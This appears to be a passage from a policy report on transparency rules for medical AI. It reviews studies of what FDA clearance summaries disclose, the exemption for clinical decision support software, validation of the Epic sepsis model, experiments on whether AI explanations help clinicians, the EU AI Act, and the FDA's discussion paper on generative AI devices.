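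The figures in the study's main text are safer to quote than those in its abstract. The abstract gives 385 as the number of summaries without a sample size, but the correct number is 368, which matches both the abstract's own percentage (53.3%) and the 323 summaries that did give one. The figures for clinical outcomes are also hard to reconcile. In the comparison over time, 33 devices reported clinical outcomes, but elsewhere the paper lists three with patient outcomes and five with efficiency results.

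A larger review, published in November 2025, scored 1,012 summaries of devices authorized up to December 2024. Its AI Characteristics Transparency Reporting score has a maximum of 17 points and covers how a company developed its model and how well the model performed. The average was 3.3. Scores rose by 0.88 points after the 2021 principles (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23).

An increase of 0.88 is about 5% of the scale. If it is a simple difference between two averages, the later average was at most about 4.2, regardless of how many devices fall in each period. More than half of all the summaries reported no performance figure. Disclosure probably did improve, but a typical summary still left out about three-quarters of what the reviewers looked for.

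Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, searched summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles from FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy medical AI: fairness, universality (testing at several sites or on several groups), traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The share of analyzed summaries with evidence on fairness, usually results by subgroup, rose from 12.8% for 2021 to 33.5% for 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%.

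Salih and colleagues counted a summary as highly transparent if it had evidence on at least three principles, and found no significant trend in the odds of high transparency (odds ratio 1.02 per year, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.19). Over the four years from 2021 to 2025, that interval allows for anything from a 40% fall in the odds to a doubling, so the result is too imprecise to show that transparency stayed the same. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an overall score.

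The evidence is most consistent on the reporting of patient groups. Salih and colleagues cite a review of 692 devices in which 3.6% of summaries, or about 25, gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the test data. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 15.5%, or about 26, for the 168 devices authorized in 2024. If the two teams used similar definitions, companies reported race or ethnicity in about as many summaries in 2024 alone as in all the earlier years the first review covered.

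Companies also disclose little in Europe. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) scored the public documents for 14 European radiology products, including Transpara, on 55 questions. The median product got 29.1% of the available points. This isn't comparable with the score of 3.3 out of 17 (19%), because Fehr and colleagues asked different questions and also counted company websites and journal articles. The four products without any scientific papers scored lowest. Only four of the 14 products were in the EU's device database, and their entries contained no information on how the companies had designed or tested the products.

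### How the denominator changes the result

Salih and colleagues retrieved 1,105 summaries, excluded 586 in which they found no relevant evidence, and calculated their percentages from the other 519. This makes disclosure look much more common than it is, because the excluded summaries are the least informative. The last column below includes them.

| Evidence on | Summaries | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
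|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robustness | 299 | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | 174 | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | 136 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | 130 | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | 43 | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | 18 | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The share of summaries with no evidence at all changes even more. Salih and colleagues report that nearly a quarter, 128 of 519, had no evidence on any of the six principles. Adding the 586 excluded summaries, which also had none, brings the total to 714 of 1,105, or 65%.

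The lower percentages are best read as minimums. The team first searched for words such as "fairness", "bias" and "robustness", but a company can report accuracy by age and sex without using any of them. The researchers then checked summaries without these words by hand, which should have caught some of the disclosures the search missed. If they missed others, the true shares are higher than those in the last column.

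Exclusions could also distort the trends. Suppose the team kept 60% of the summaries from 2021 and 40% of those from 2025, and none of the excluded summaries contained fairness evidence. The share of all summaries with fairness evidence would then have risen from 7.7% to 13.4%, much less than the reported rise from 12.8% to 33.5%. An auditor would need to know how many summaries the team excluded each year before quoting a trend from this study.

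### Why a rise after 2021 doesn't show that guidance worked

If disclosure was already rising before the FDA published its principles, the later average would be higher even if the principles had no effect. Suppose the share of summaries with subgroup results rose by two percentage points every year, from 0% in 2016 to 14% in 2023. The average would triple from 4% for 2016–2020 to 12% for 2021–2023, even though the yearly increase did not change in 2021.

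The timing in the studies is also imprecise. Lin and colleagues count all devices from 2021 as "after", but the principles came out in October of that year, and many companies with a clearance in late 2021 had filed their submissions months earlier. The date ranges in the paper's table add to the confusion because both include 2021. Salih and colleagues have no earlier period for comparison, so they can show whether disclosure kept improving after 2021, but not whether anything the FDA published that year caused any improvement.

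At about the same time, researchers and journalists paid more attention to racial bias in medical algorithms, and FDA reviewers may have asked for subgroup results more often. The binding special controls for triage software, which require subgroup testing, could also have had an effect, because companies have brought many such products to market since 2018. Some of the improvement that researchers link to voluntary principles may therefore have come from these requirements.

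Changes in the mix of devices could make disclosure appear to improve when it had not, or hide a real improvement. If repeat clearances, which tend to have less informative summaries, became more common after 2021, average disclosure could fall even if companies disclosed more about each new product.

A control group would help to separate these causes. The 2021 principles apply to machine learning devices, so researchers could score the summaries of similar software without AI from the same years. The estimated effect would be

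effect = (AI after − AI before) − (other after − other before).

If subgroup reporting rose from 3% to 19% for AI devices and from 2% to 12% for other software, the estimated effect of the principles would be 16 − 10, or 6 percentage points. This assumes that reporting would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the principles. The estimate would be too low if the principles also increased reporting for other software, which is likely where the same company makes both kinds.

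None of the three studies has such a group. Researchers could also compare device types whose special controls call for subgroup testing with types whose special controls don't. That would test whether binding rules work better than advice, which is the more useful question for a regulator choosing between them.

The studies also can't show whether the newest documents changed disclosure. Lin and colleagues' data end in July 2023 and the 17-point review's data end in December 2024, both before the draft guidance with the sample model card. Salih and colleagues' data cover only one year after it. None of the studies can be used to assess HTI-1, because developers put its source attributes in health record software, not in FDA summaries.

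### Whether disclosure changed purchasing, use or safety

A rule that makes companies disclose more benefits patients only if the information changes what someone does. No published study appears to measure whether disclosure about AI devices changed which products hospitals bought, how clinicians used them or how many patients were harmed.

*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1* asserts, without data, that the rule led several large academic hospitals to adopt model cards as a standard format in their reviews of AI tools. That would be a real change in procedure, but showing that it improved purchasing would require examples of tools that a hospital rejected or restricted because of what was on the card.

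The evidence on use is mostly about what people want. Hekler and Buettner cite a survey in which more than 90% of physicians wanted detailed information on validation. ONC's view that few clinicians open a model card during care could still be right, since a doctor may want the evidence to exist but expect a colleague to have checked it. Health record software could test ONC's claim directly by logging how often clinicians open the cards, but those counts would miss a committee that downloads a card once before a purchase.

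Surveys of hospitals also don't show whether disclosure encourages hospitals to check their AI. Conteh and colleagues cite one in which 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted AI assessed its accuracy, and another in which 47.4% of hospitals did not assess it. A survey would also have to record what each vendor disclosed. Even then, an association would not prove that disclosure led to more checks, because careful hospitals may both demand more information and do more checks.

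The lack of evidence matters most for safety. The association between recalls and missing clinical studies may have other causes, and it concerns testing more than disclosure. An effect of disclosure alone would be hard to detect. For example, if 19% of summaries had subgroup results, half of hospitals read them and a fifth of those hospitals changed their decision as a result, disclosure would change about 2% of purchases, and only some of those changes would prevent an injury.

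Disclosure requirements could also improve devices even if nobody reads the disclosures. A company that must publish its device's accuracy for older patients has a reason to improve a poor result before filing. But if it must publish only the analyses it has done, it can avoid reporting a poor result by not analyzing older patients separately. A rule that names the required subgroups would prevent this, unlike a general request for openness.

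The kind of information a company discloses may matter as much as the amount. Nonalgorithmic contrasts model cards with records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The reviewers were not necessarily right each time, but a description of the model's training data could not have revealed the disagreement.

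The end of HTI-1's requirements lets researchers study the effect of losing disclosure. Some developers will probably stop maintaining their model cards after 28 December, while others will continue because customers insist. Researchers could follow the same hospitals before and after the change and record which tools they reject, restrict or switch off. This would be better than comparing hospitals that keep the cards with hospitals that lose them, since those that keep them may be more careful in general.

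Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. Hospitals should also save copies of their current cards before the rule takes effect. Without them, a hospital may be unable to compare a tool's performance with what the developer originally reported.

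## Whether requirements to explain outputs have mattered

An explanation, unlike a model card, covers a single output, such as why a program gave one patient a high risk score. The FDA generally clears AI devices without requiring such explanations. They matter more for software that uses a patient's records to advise clinicians, because a company can sometimes avoid device regulation altogether by letting the clinician check the basis for the advice.

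### What the FDA asks for before clearance

The summary regulation and some special controls require a company to describe its device and algorithm, but it can do so without explaining any individual output. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance does not require explainability either, and only 18 of the 519 summaries that Salih and colleagues analyzed had evidence on explainability.

The FDA has authorized prominent devices that do not explain their outputs. Hekler and Buettner cite LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic eye disease on its own and reports a result without an explanation. It is in use at more than 1,000 US sites. Aidoc's aneurysm program sends the specialist only an unmarked preview image.

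Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, argued that existing law already required explainability, though often "to an uncertain degree". Their survey covered European data protection law as well as device rules, and they noted that approval depended heavily on how each auditing body interpreted the law. In the US, at least, a device can reach the market without explaining individual results, as LumineticsCore did.

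### The exemption for advice that clinicians can check

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. The current guidance on this exclusion is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, a software function must meet four criteria:

1. **No images or signals.** It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
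2. **Medical information.** It displays, analyzes or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendations.** It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. **Independent review.** It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

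The exemption excludes software that analyzes medical images, so a company can't take a program that reads scans out of device regulation by explaining its outputs. This rules out most of the FDA's AI list, which is mainly radiology. The exemption is mainly relevant to software that works from written records and individual test results. Congress also let the government bring exempt software back under device rules, through a formal order, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

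The FDA's examples show how much depends on independent review. One is a program that ranks treatments for depression.

| Criterion | What the depression program does | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Uses the diagnosis and demographics in the patient's record | Yes |
| Medical information | Compares them with outcomes in a database of clinical studies | Yes |
| Recommendations | Gives the clinician a ranked list of authorized treatments | Yes |
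| Independent review | Doesn't provide the full study reports, show which studies best match the patient, or give the warnings in the treatments' labeling | No |

The program is therefore a device. The FDA also describes a very similar program that ranks chemotherapy drugs but is not a device, because it shows the clinician the missing information. The FDA gives no accuracy figure for either program.

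Explaining a program's outputs is therefore an alternative to FDA review. The maker of the depression program could add the missing information and sell the program without seeking FDA authorization. If it prefers not to explain its method, it can seek authorization for the program as a device, which generally doesn't require an explanation.

A machine-learning program has to offer more than a list of studies. In another example, a program uses the radiologist's written report and the rest of the patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites and discloses a summary of its performance. The FDA still counts it as a device because the clinician can't see which information the program used, how the training and test cases were distributed, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

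The last of these explains an individual output, while the others describe inputs and testing. The FDA also recommends that companies describe their validation results and tell the clinician when expected data are missing. Independent review, as the FDA interprets it, therefore combines explanation with the kind of disclosure found in a good model card.

### From the 2022 guidance to the January 2026 revision

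The FDA has reinterpreted the criteria several times, although Congress has not changed them. The law firm Akin Gump, in *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, notes that the September 2022 guidance significantly narrowed the exemption compared with a 2019 draft. The guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption. TechTarget reported that the programs the FDA listed as devices included those that predict sepsis, detect a patient's deterioration or flag possible opioid addiction.

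The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Staff explained the changes at an online meeting in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The main change concerns software that gives one specific recommendation or risk score instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the recommendations criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

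A company can now offer, without FDA clearance, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, weight, smoking and a blood test, provided that clinicians can review the basis for the score. If the program predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, the FDA still intends to regulate it, because the clinician would not have time for that review. An official added that a 24-hour prediction does not automatically rule out the exemption, so a company has to judge how quickly the clinician must act.

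Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not "a fundamental deregulatory shift". An article on JD Supra, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, calls the FDA's recent actions significant and includes among them its 7 January withdrawal of guidance on the clinical evaluation of software. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the revision lets more single-answer programs avoid review but does not relax the requirement that clinicians be able to check the advice.

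The FDA's decision not to enforce its rules is also less secure than an exemption. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that in both cases the product does not have to meet device requirements, but that the regulatory implications differ. A program that meets all four criteria is not a device under the statute, but a single-score program still is, and the FDA could resume enforcement by changing its guidance.

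### What exempt software leaves out of the public record

If a program is not a device, its maker files no 510(k) submission, so there is no clearance summary, product code or entry on the FDA's AI list. The duty to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions applies to devices, so an auditor is also unlikely to find reports in MAUDE or entries in the recall database. An auditor therefore cannot judge the program's safety from the absence of records in these databases.

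A program might be missing from the list because it meets all four criteria, because the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules against that device, because the company wrongly concluded that the program was exempt, or because the FDA authorized it but missed it when compiling the list. An auditor can rule out the last possibility by searching the 510(k), De Novo and PMA databases by company and product name. To distinguish the others, the auditor has to ask the company which criteria it relies on and why.

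The company normally makes the first decision about whether its software qualifies. It can ask the FDA for an opinion but doesn't have to. The FDA has no specific recommendations on how to test whether clinicians can review the basis for the software's advice, but it may ask for evidence that they can if it doubts a company's conclusion. At the March meeting, an official said that software based on a large language model could qualify if it enables independent review, but did not say how a company should show that it does.

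Other agencies cover only part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims about AI, as Conteh and colleagues note, but it does not test medical software before sale. HTI-1's source attributes help with tools in health record software, but only until 28 December. A hospital buying a program sold as exempt should ask for the material meant to make independent review possible. If the company can't produce it, the program may not be exempt.

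### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's sepsis risk from the health record, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported.

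At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the Epic Sepsis Model flagged 18% of hospitalized patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalizations, or about 70 in every 1,000. Among those 1,000, the model would flag 180 patients, and only about 23 of them, or one in eight, would have sepsis.

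Epic disputed the result. One of the researchers says in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise. Results from later tests at other hospitals also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where patients had more sepsis, cancer and other conditions.

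The model was not a mathematical black box. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …,

where *p* is the estimated risk, each *x* is an input such as a temperature, and each *b* is a fixed weight. Epic could have shown exactly how much each input raised or lowered a patient's score. That would not have revealed that the model missed two-thirds of cases, because a missed case produces no alert to explain. Only a comparison with patients' eventual diagnoses could show this.

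Explanations might still have exposed one weakness in the model, its use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who saw that an antibiotic order had raised a patient's score would have known that someone already suspected an infection, so the alert added little.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes its scores harder to trace by hand, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

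| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The less transparent version was more accurate at every site, which shows that a model that is easier to explain is not necessarily safer. The comparison doesn't show that reducing transparency improves accuracy, because Epic also changed its methods in other ways and all four health systems had adapted the new version to their own patients.

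Version 2 still has serious limitations. The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37, so the same score can mean different things at different hospitals. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A sensitivity of 60% among the remaining 70% means the model caught only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan in advance.

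*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians its scores. The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. It was 0.89 with the definition used to train the model, but 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, which is more relevant to a hospital that mainly wants to monitor inpatients.

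Neither 2026 study measured whether the model saved lives. Both found many false alarms, so a hospital needs to test the model on its own patients and plan how staff will handle the alerts. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1, according to Epic's figures. Another 95, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2.

Hekler and Buettner list Epic's sepsis model as exempt decision support under FDA guidance, but it is not a clear case of exempt software. The FDA gives software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as an example of a device. Such software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports time-critical decisions, so it fails both the recommendations and independent review criteria for exemption. This doesn't prove that Epic needed a clearance, because the guidance is not binding and the example does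 not name Epic.

The FDA's reasoning also limits the legal effect of explanations. The agency warns that automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, is worse in urgent situations. A company could explain every sepsis alert in detail and still need FDA authorization, because the clinician may not have time to read the explanation.

### Experiments on whether explanations help clinicians

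*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., JAMA, 2023) is the best-known experiment on whether explanations help clinicians who do have time to read them. In it, 457 US clinicians judged whether patients in written cases had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, treat old age as a sign of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw images highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the AI.

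| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

*Changes are from a baseline accuracy of 73.0%.*

Explanations should have been most useful with the biased model, since they often highlighted areas that had little to do with the disease. But they recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it shows that explanations of this kind do not reliably protect clinicians from a bad model.

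If these effects were the same in practice, the AI without explanations would do more harm than good once about 20% of cases were like the biased ones, and the AI with explanations once about 33% were. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that reducing the number of bad predictions matters more than explaining them.

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept correct advice without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays. Some saw the relevant part of the image highlighted, while others got a more general account of how the AI reached its conclusions. When the advice was correct, physicians with highlighted images were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the others. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. The experiment compared two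 kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how physicians would have done without an explanation.

Two experiments from 2025 had more favorable results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists assess images of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that gave explanations in dermatologists' own terms than with one that gave none. The advantage is real but small, and each dermatologist saw only 16 images.

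Nicolson and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, studied sonographers who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. AI predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but that further improvement could have been due to chance. Some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them, which the average does not show.

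Explanations seem to help in some settings, but less than the predictions themselves do. The explanations that dermatologists found useful were in clinical language, and the clinical language might matter more than showing which parts of the image the AI used. Comparing the experiments can't establish this, because they used different tasks, models and users. They also used stored cases, and none measured patient outcomes.

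Many other studies have measured trust, which is a poor substitute for accuracy. Hekler and Buettner cite a review of ten studies. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI in five of them, had no significant effect in three, and could raise or lower it in two. More trust is good only if the AI is right, so an explanation that makes a doctor equally confident in correct and incorrect outputs could raise trust and cause more errors.

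How much patients say they value explainability depends heavily on the question. In one survey that Hekler and Buettner cite, patients gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). But when members of British citizens' juries had to choose between a more accurate and a more explainable AI system for health care, 86% to 92% chose accuracy. Patients may want explanations but be unwilling to accept more errors to get them.

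### Explanation or validation

The main argument for explanations is that validation measures average performance, while a clinician has to treat one patient. A program with 95% accuracy is wrong for one patient in 20, and an explanation might show which one, for example by revealing that the program used another patient's test result or an out-of-date diagnosis. Explanations also give patients and doctors something specific to challenge when they disagree with a recommendation.

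Explanations can help developers, too. Petersen and colleagues describe a program that diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. Another, for detecting melanoma, was influenced by surgeons' skin markings. A program that relies on such shortcuts can score well if the test images contain the same ones as the training images. An explanation that highlights the ink gives the developer a reason to test the program on the same moles with and without markings.

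The main objection to requiring explanations is that many of them don't describe how the program reached its answer. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, a 2021 article in Science, Babic and colleagues distinguish models that people can understand directly, such as a short weighted sum, from opaque models explained afterwards with a second, simpler model. They argue that explanations of the second kind give users only "ersatz understanding".

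To explain a patient's sepsis score, a common method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, such as one with a higher temperature, and records the program's score for each. It then fits a simple formula to those scores and presents the formula's largest weights as the reasons. But the weights come from the simple formula, which may match the program closely for some patients and badly for others. LIME may also give different reasons if it alters the data differently.

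Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related criticism in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). An image that highlights part of a lung shows where the program found useful information, but not what it found there or whether it used that information sensibly. A doctor may assume the program noticed the same shadow the doctor sees. The researchers conclude that explanations are a poor way to judge individual decisions and that thorough validation, including at outside hospitals, is a better safeguard.

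The evidence mostly supports critics of explanation requirements. The Michigan researchers discovered the Epic model's poor accuracy by comparing its scores with diagnoses, and in the JAMA experiment, explanations did little to protect clinicians from the biased model. The critics' argument is weaker for models that people can understand directly, because explanations of those models are accurate by construction. Such a model can still be wrong, as Epic's first version was.

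Validation can't replace every kind of explanation, and some of the most useful kinds don't require understanding how the model works. Version 2 of Epic's model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. A clinician who saw a notice that the blood count was missing would know not to rely on that patient's score, which they couldn't learn from an average sensitivity. The FDA already recommends notices about missing data as part of independent review, and they are easy to provide and verify.

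A regulator could therefore require companies to validate every program that affects important decisions and to disclose the inputs behind each output. It could ask for more elaborate explanations only where a company relies on them as a safeguard. The company should then test those explanations with real users, including on cases where the program is wrong. Without those cases, a test might show only that explanations make people agree with the program.

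The effect of the Cures Act's approach is hard to judge because the software it exempts leaves so little public evidence. The Act gives companies a reason to make their software's advice easier to check, but there is no public count of companies that did so to avoid FDA review. The public record also does not show whether patients are safer with exempt software that clinicians can check than with opaque software that the FDA has reviewed.

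### Explanation duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies most AI medical devices that need outside assessment as high-risk systems. Article 13 requires their makers to design them so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Hekler and Buettner note that the instructions must also describe any technical capabilities for explaining outputs. The Act requires this information only "where applicable", so the article does not clearly require a separate explanation with every result.

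Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closer to a right to an explanation. People significantly affected by a decision can ask whoever used the AI to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. If a hospital's AI misread a patient's scan, the patient would usually have to rely on other laws.

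Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. The latest consolidated text of the Act gives the dates in force. Even when the duties apply, a European device could meet Article 13 with clear instructions, without explaining individual results to its users.

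## What device clearance teaches about evaluating general-purpose AI

A company needs the FDA's permission to sell software for detecting strokes, but a developer can release a general-purpose AI model in the US without any agency's authorization. Developers of these models largely decide how to test them and what to publish. The FDA's device records are therefore useful evidence of what happens when a regulator sets conditions for release. The two fields overlap in medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content.

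### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices

On 18 August 2026, the FDA's device center asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not even draft guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later.

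A company can test a program that reads scans on a representative sample of scans, but a chatbot accepts almost any question and may answer the same one differently each time. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA doubts a company could test enough of the possible inputs and outputs.

The FDA is considering judging each function's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The examples below come from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

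| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department |
| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its risk. Reviewers would also consider whether a long conversation could drift from giving general information to telling a patient what to do. A device would fail if it sent everyone to the emergency department or if it sent too few people there.

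Before authorization, the company would test the finished product, not just the model inside it. The FDA calls its approach "competency-based" because it borrows from the way medicine examines and licenses doctors. Benchmarks would cover ten areas, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's scope, and giving consistent answers when someone rewords a question. The company would then confirm the results with one or more of these methods:

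- running the device on existing inputs from real patients
- shadow deployment, which means recording its outputs in a working clinic without letting them affect care
- consultations with actors trained to play patients
- review by clinicians of its outputs on real cases
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial

Lenz, a device regulation specialist, points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that these steps are essentially what engineers already call verification and validation. Lenz's more serious criticism is that the FDA does not discuss how a company should specify what a device with open-ended outputs is supposed to do. Pass marks depend on that specification. For example, a company can't set a target for correct referrals until it has defined which patients the device should refer.

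The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, has argued for this since 2024, saying that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. Lenz notes that the FDA has accepted the idea in principle for other devices but has been reluctant to use it.

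That reluctance seems justified while companies publish so little about monitoring and often lack the diagnoses needed to detect a decline in performance. Rerunning the original benchmarks, one of the FDA's suggestions, would help if the software had changed, but it would not reveal a change in patients because the test cases would stay the same.

Many device makers will rely on a model that another developer may update at any time. The FDA suggests letting the developer voluntarily file a confidential description of the model's training data, known failures in health care and update policy. A device maker could refer to this file with the developer's permission but would still have to show that its own product works. The file would help FDA reviewers but not outside auditors, who could not see it.

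### What the comments disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One dispute is about who should be responsible for a device's performance. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. An earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices produced a similar split. Patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, while device companies opposed new requirements, Healthcare Dive reported.

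Commenters also disagree about what to test. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to claims of general "competency" and calls for tests of specific tasks, such as recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. The Chamber's members have an interest in narrower tests, but the objection is sound. A doctor who passes an exam can usually handle related problems, whereas a language model may fail on a slightly different version of a question it answered correctly.

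The Chamber's argument about tools for patients is less convincing. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether these tools are riskier than tools for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge an output. The Chamber replies that a tool that suggests topics for a future appointment is safer than one that recommends changing a dose now. That is true, but the two examples differ in urgency. When the advice is equally urgent, a patient is still less likely than a nurse to notice a mistake.

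After the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI, in November 2024, stakeholders disagreed about whether the agency needed new rules. The device industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.

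### Whether the FDA has authorized such a device

Whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device depends on what counts as one. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorized any. But three months earlier, the company UpDoc had announced clearance of what it calls the first medical software with patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

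UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The law firm Steptoe explains in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* that the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates doses under a plan set by the patient's clinician. The two statements may therefore be compatible if the government counts only devices that use generative AI for medical calculations.

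The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc (K253281) refers to a "Conversation Service" but never mentions a language model. It lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable", although the company submitted usability studies and software tests. UpDoc's authorized change control plan requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. None of the plan's six categories of change explicitly covers replacing the language model, so the public can't tell what the company would have to do before replacing it.

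The FDA's September 2026 list doesn't help either, because it doesn't show what type of AI a device uses.

In 2025 Aidoc announced an FDA clearance for rib fracture triage software built on its own foundation model for medical images. By the company's account, then, at least one device on the market is built on a foundation model, though it produces alerts rather than written advice.

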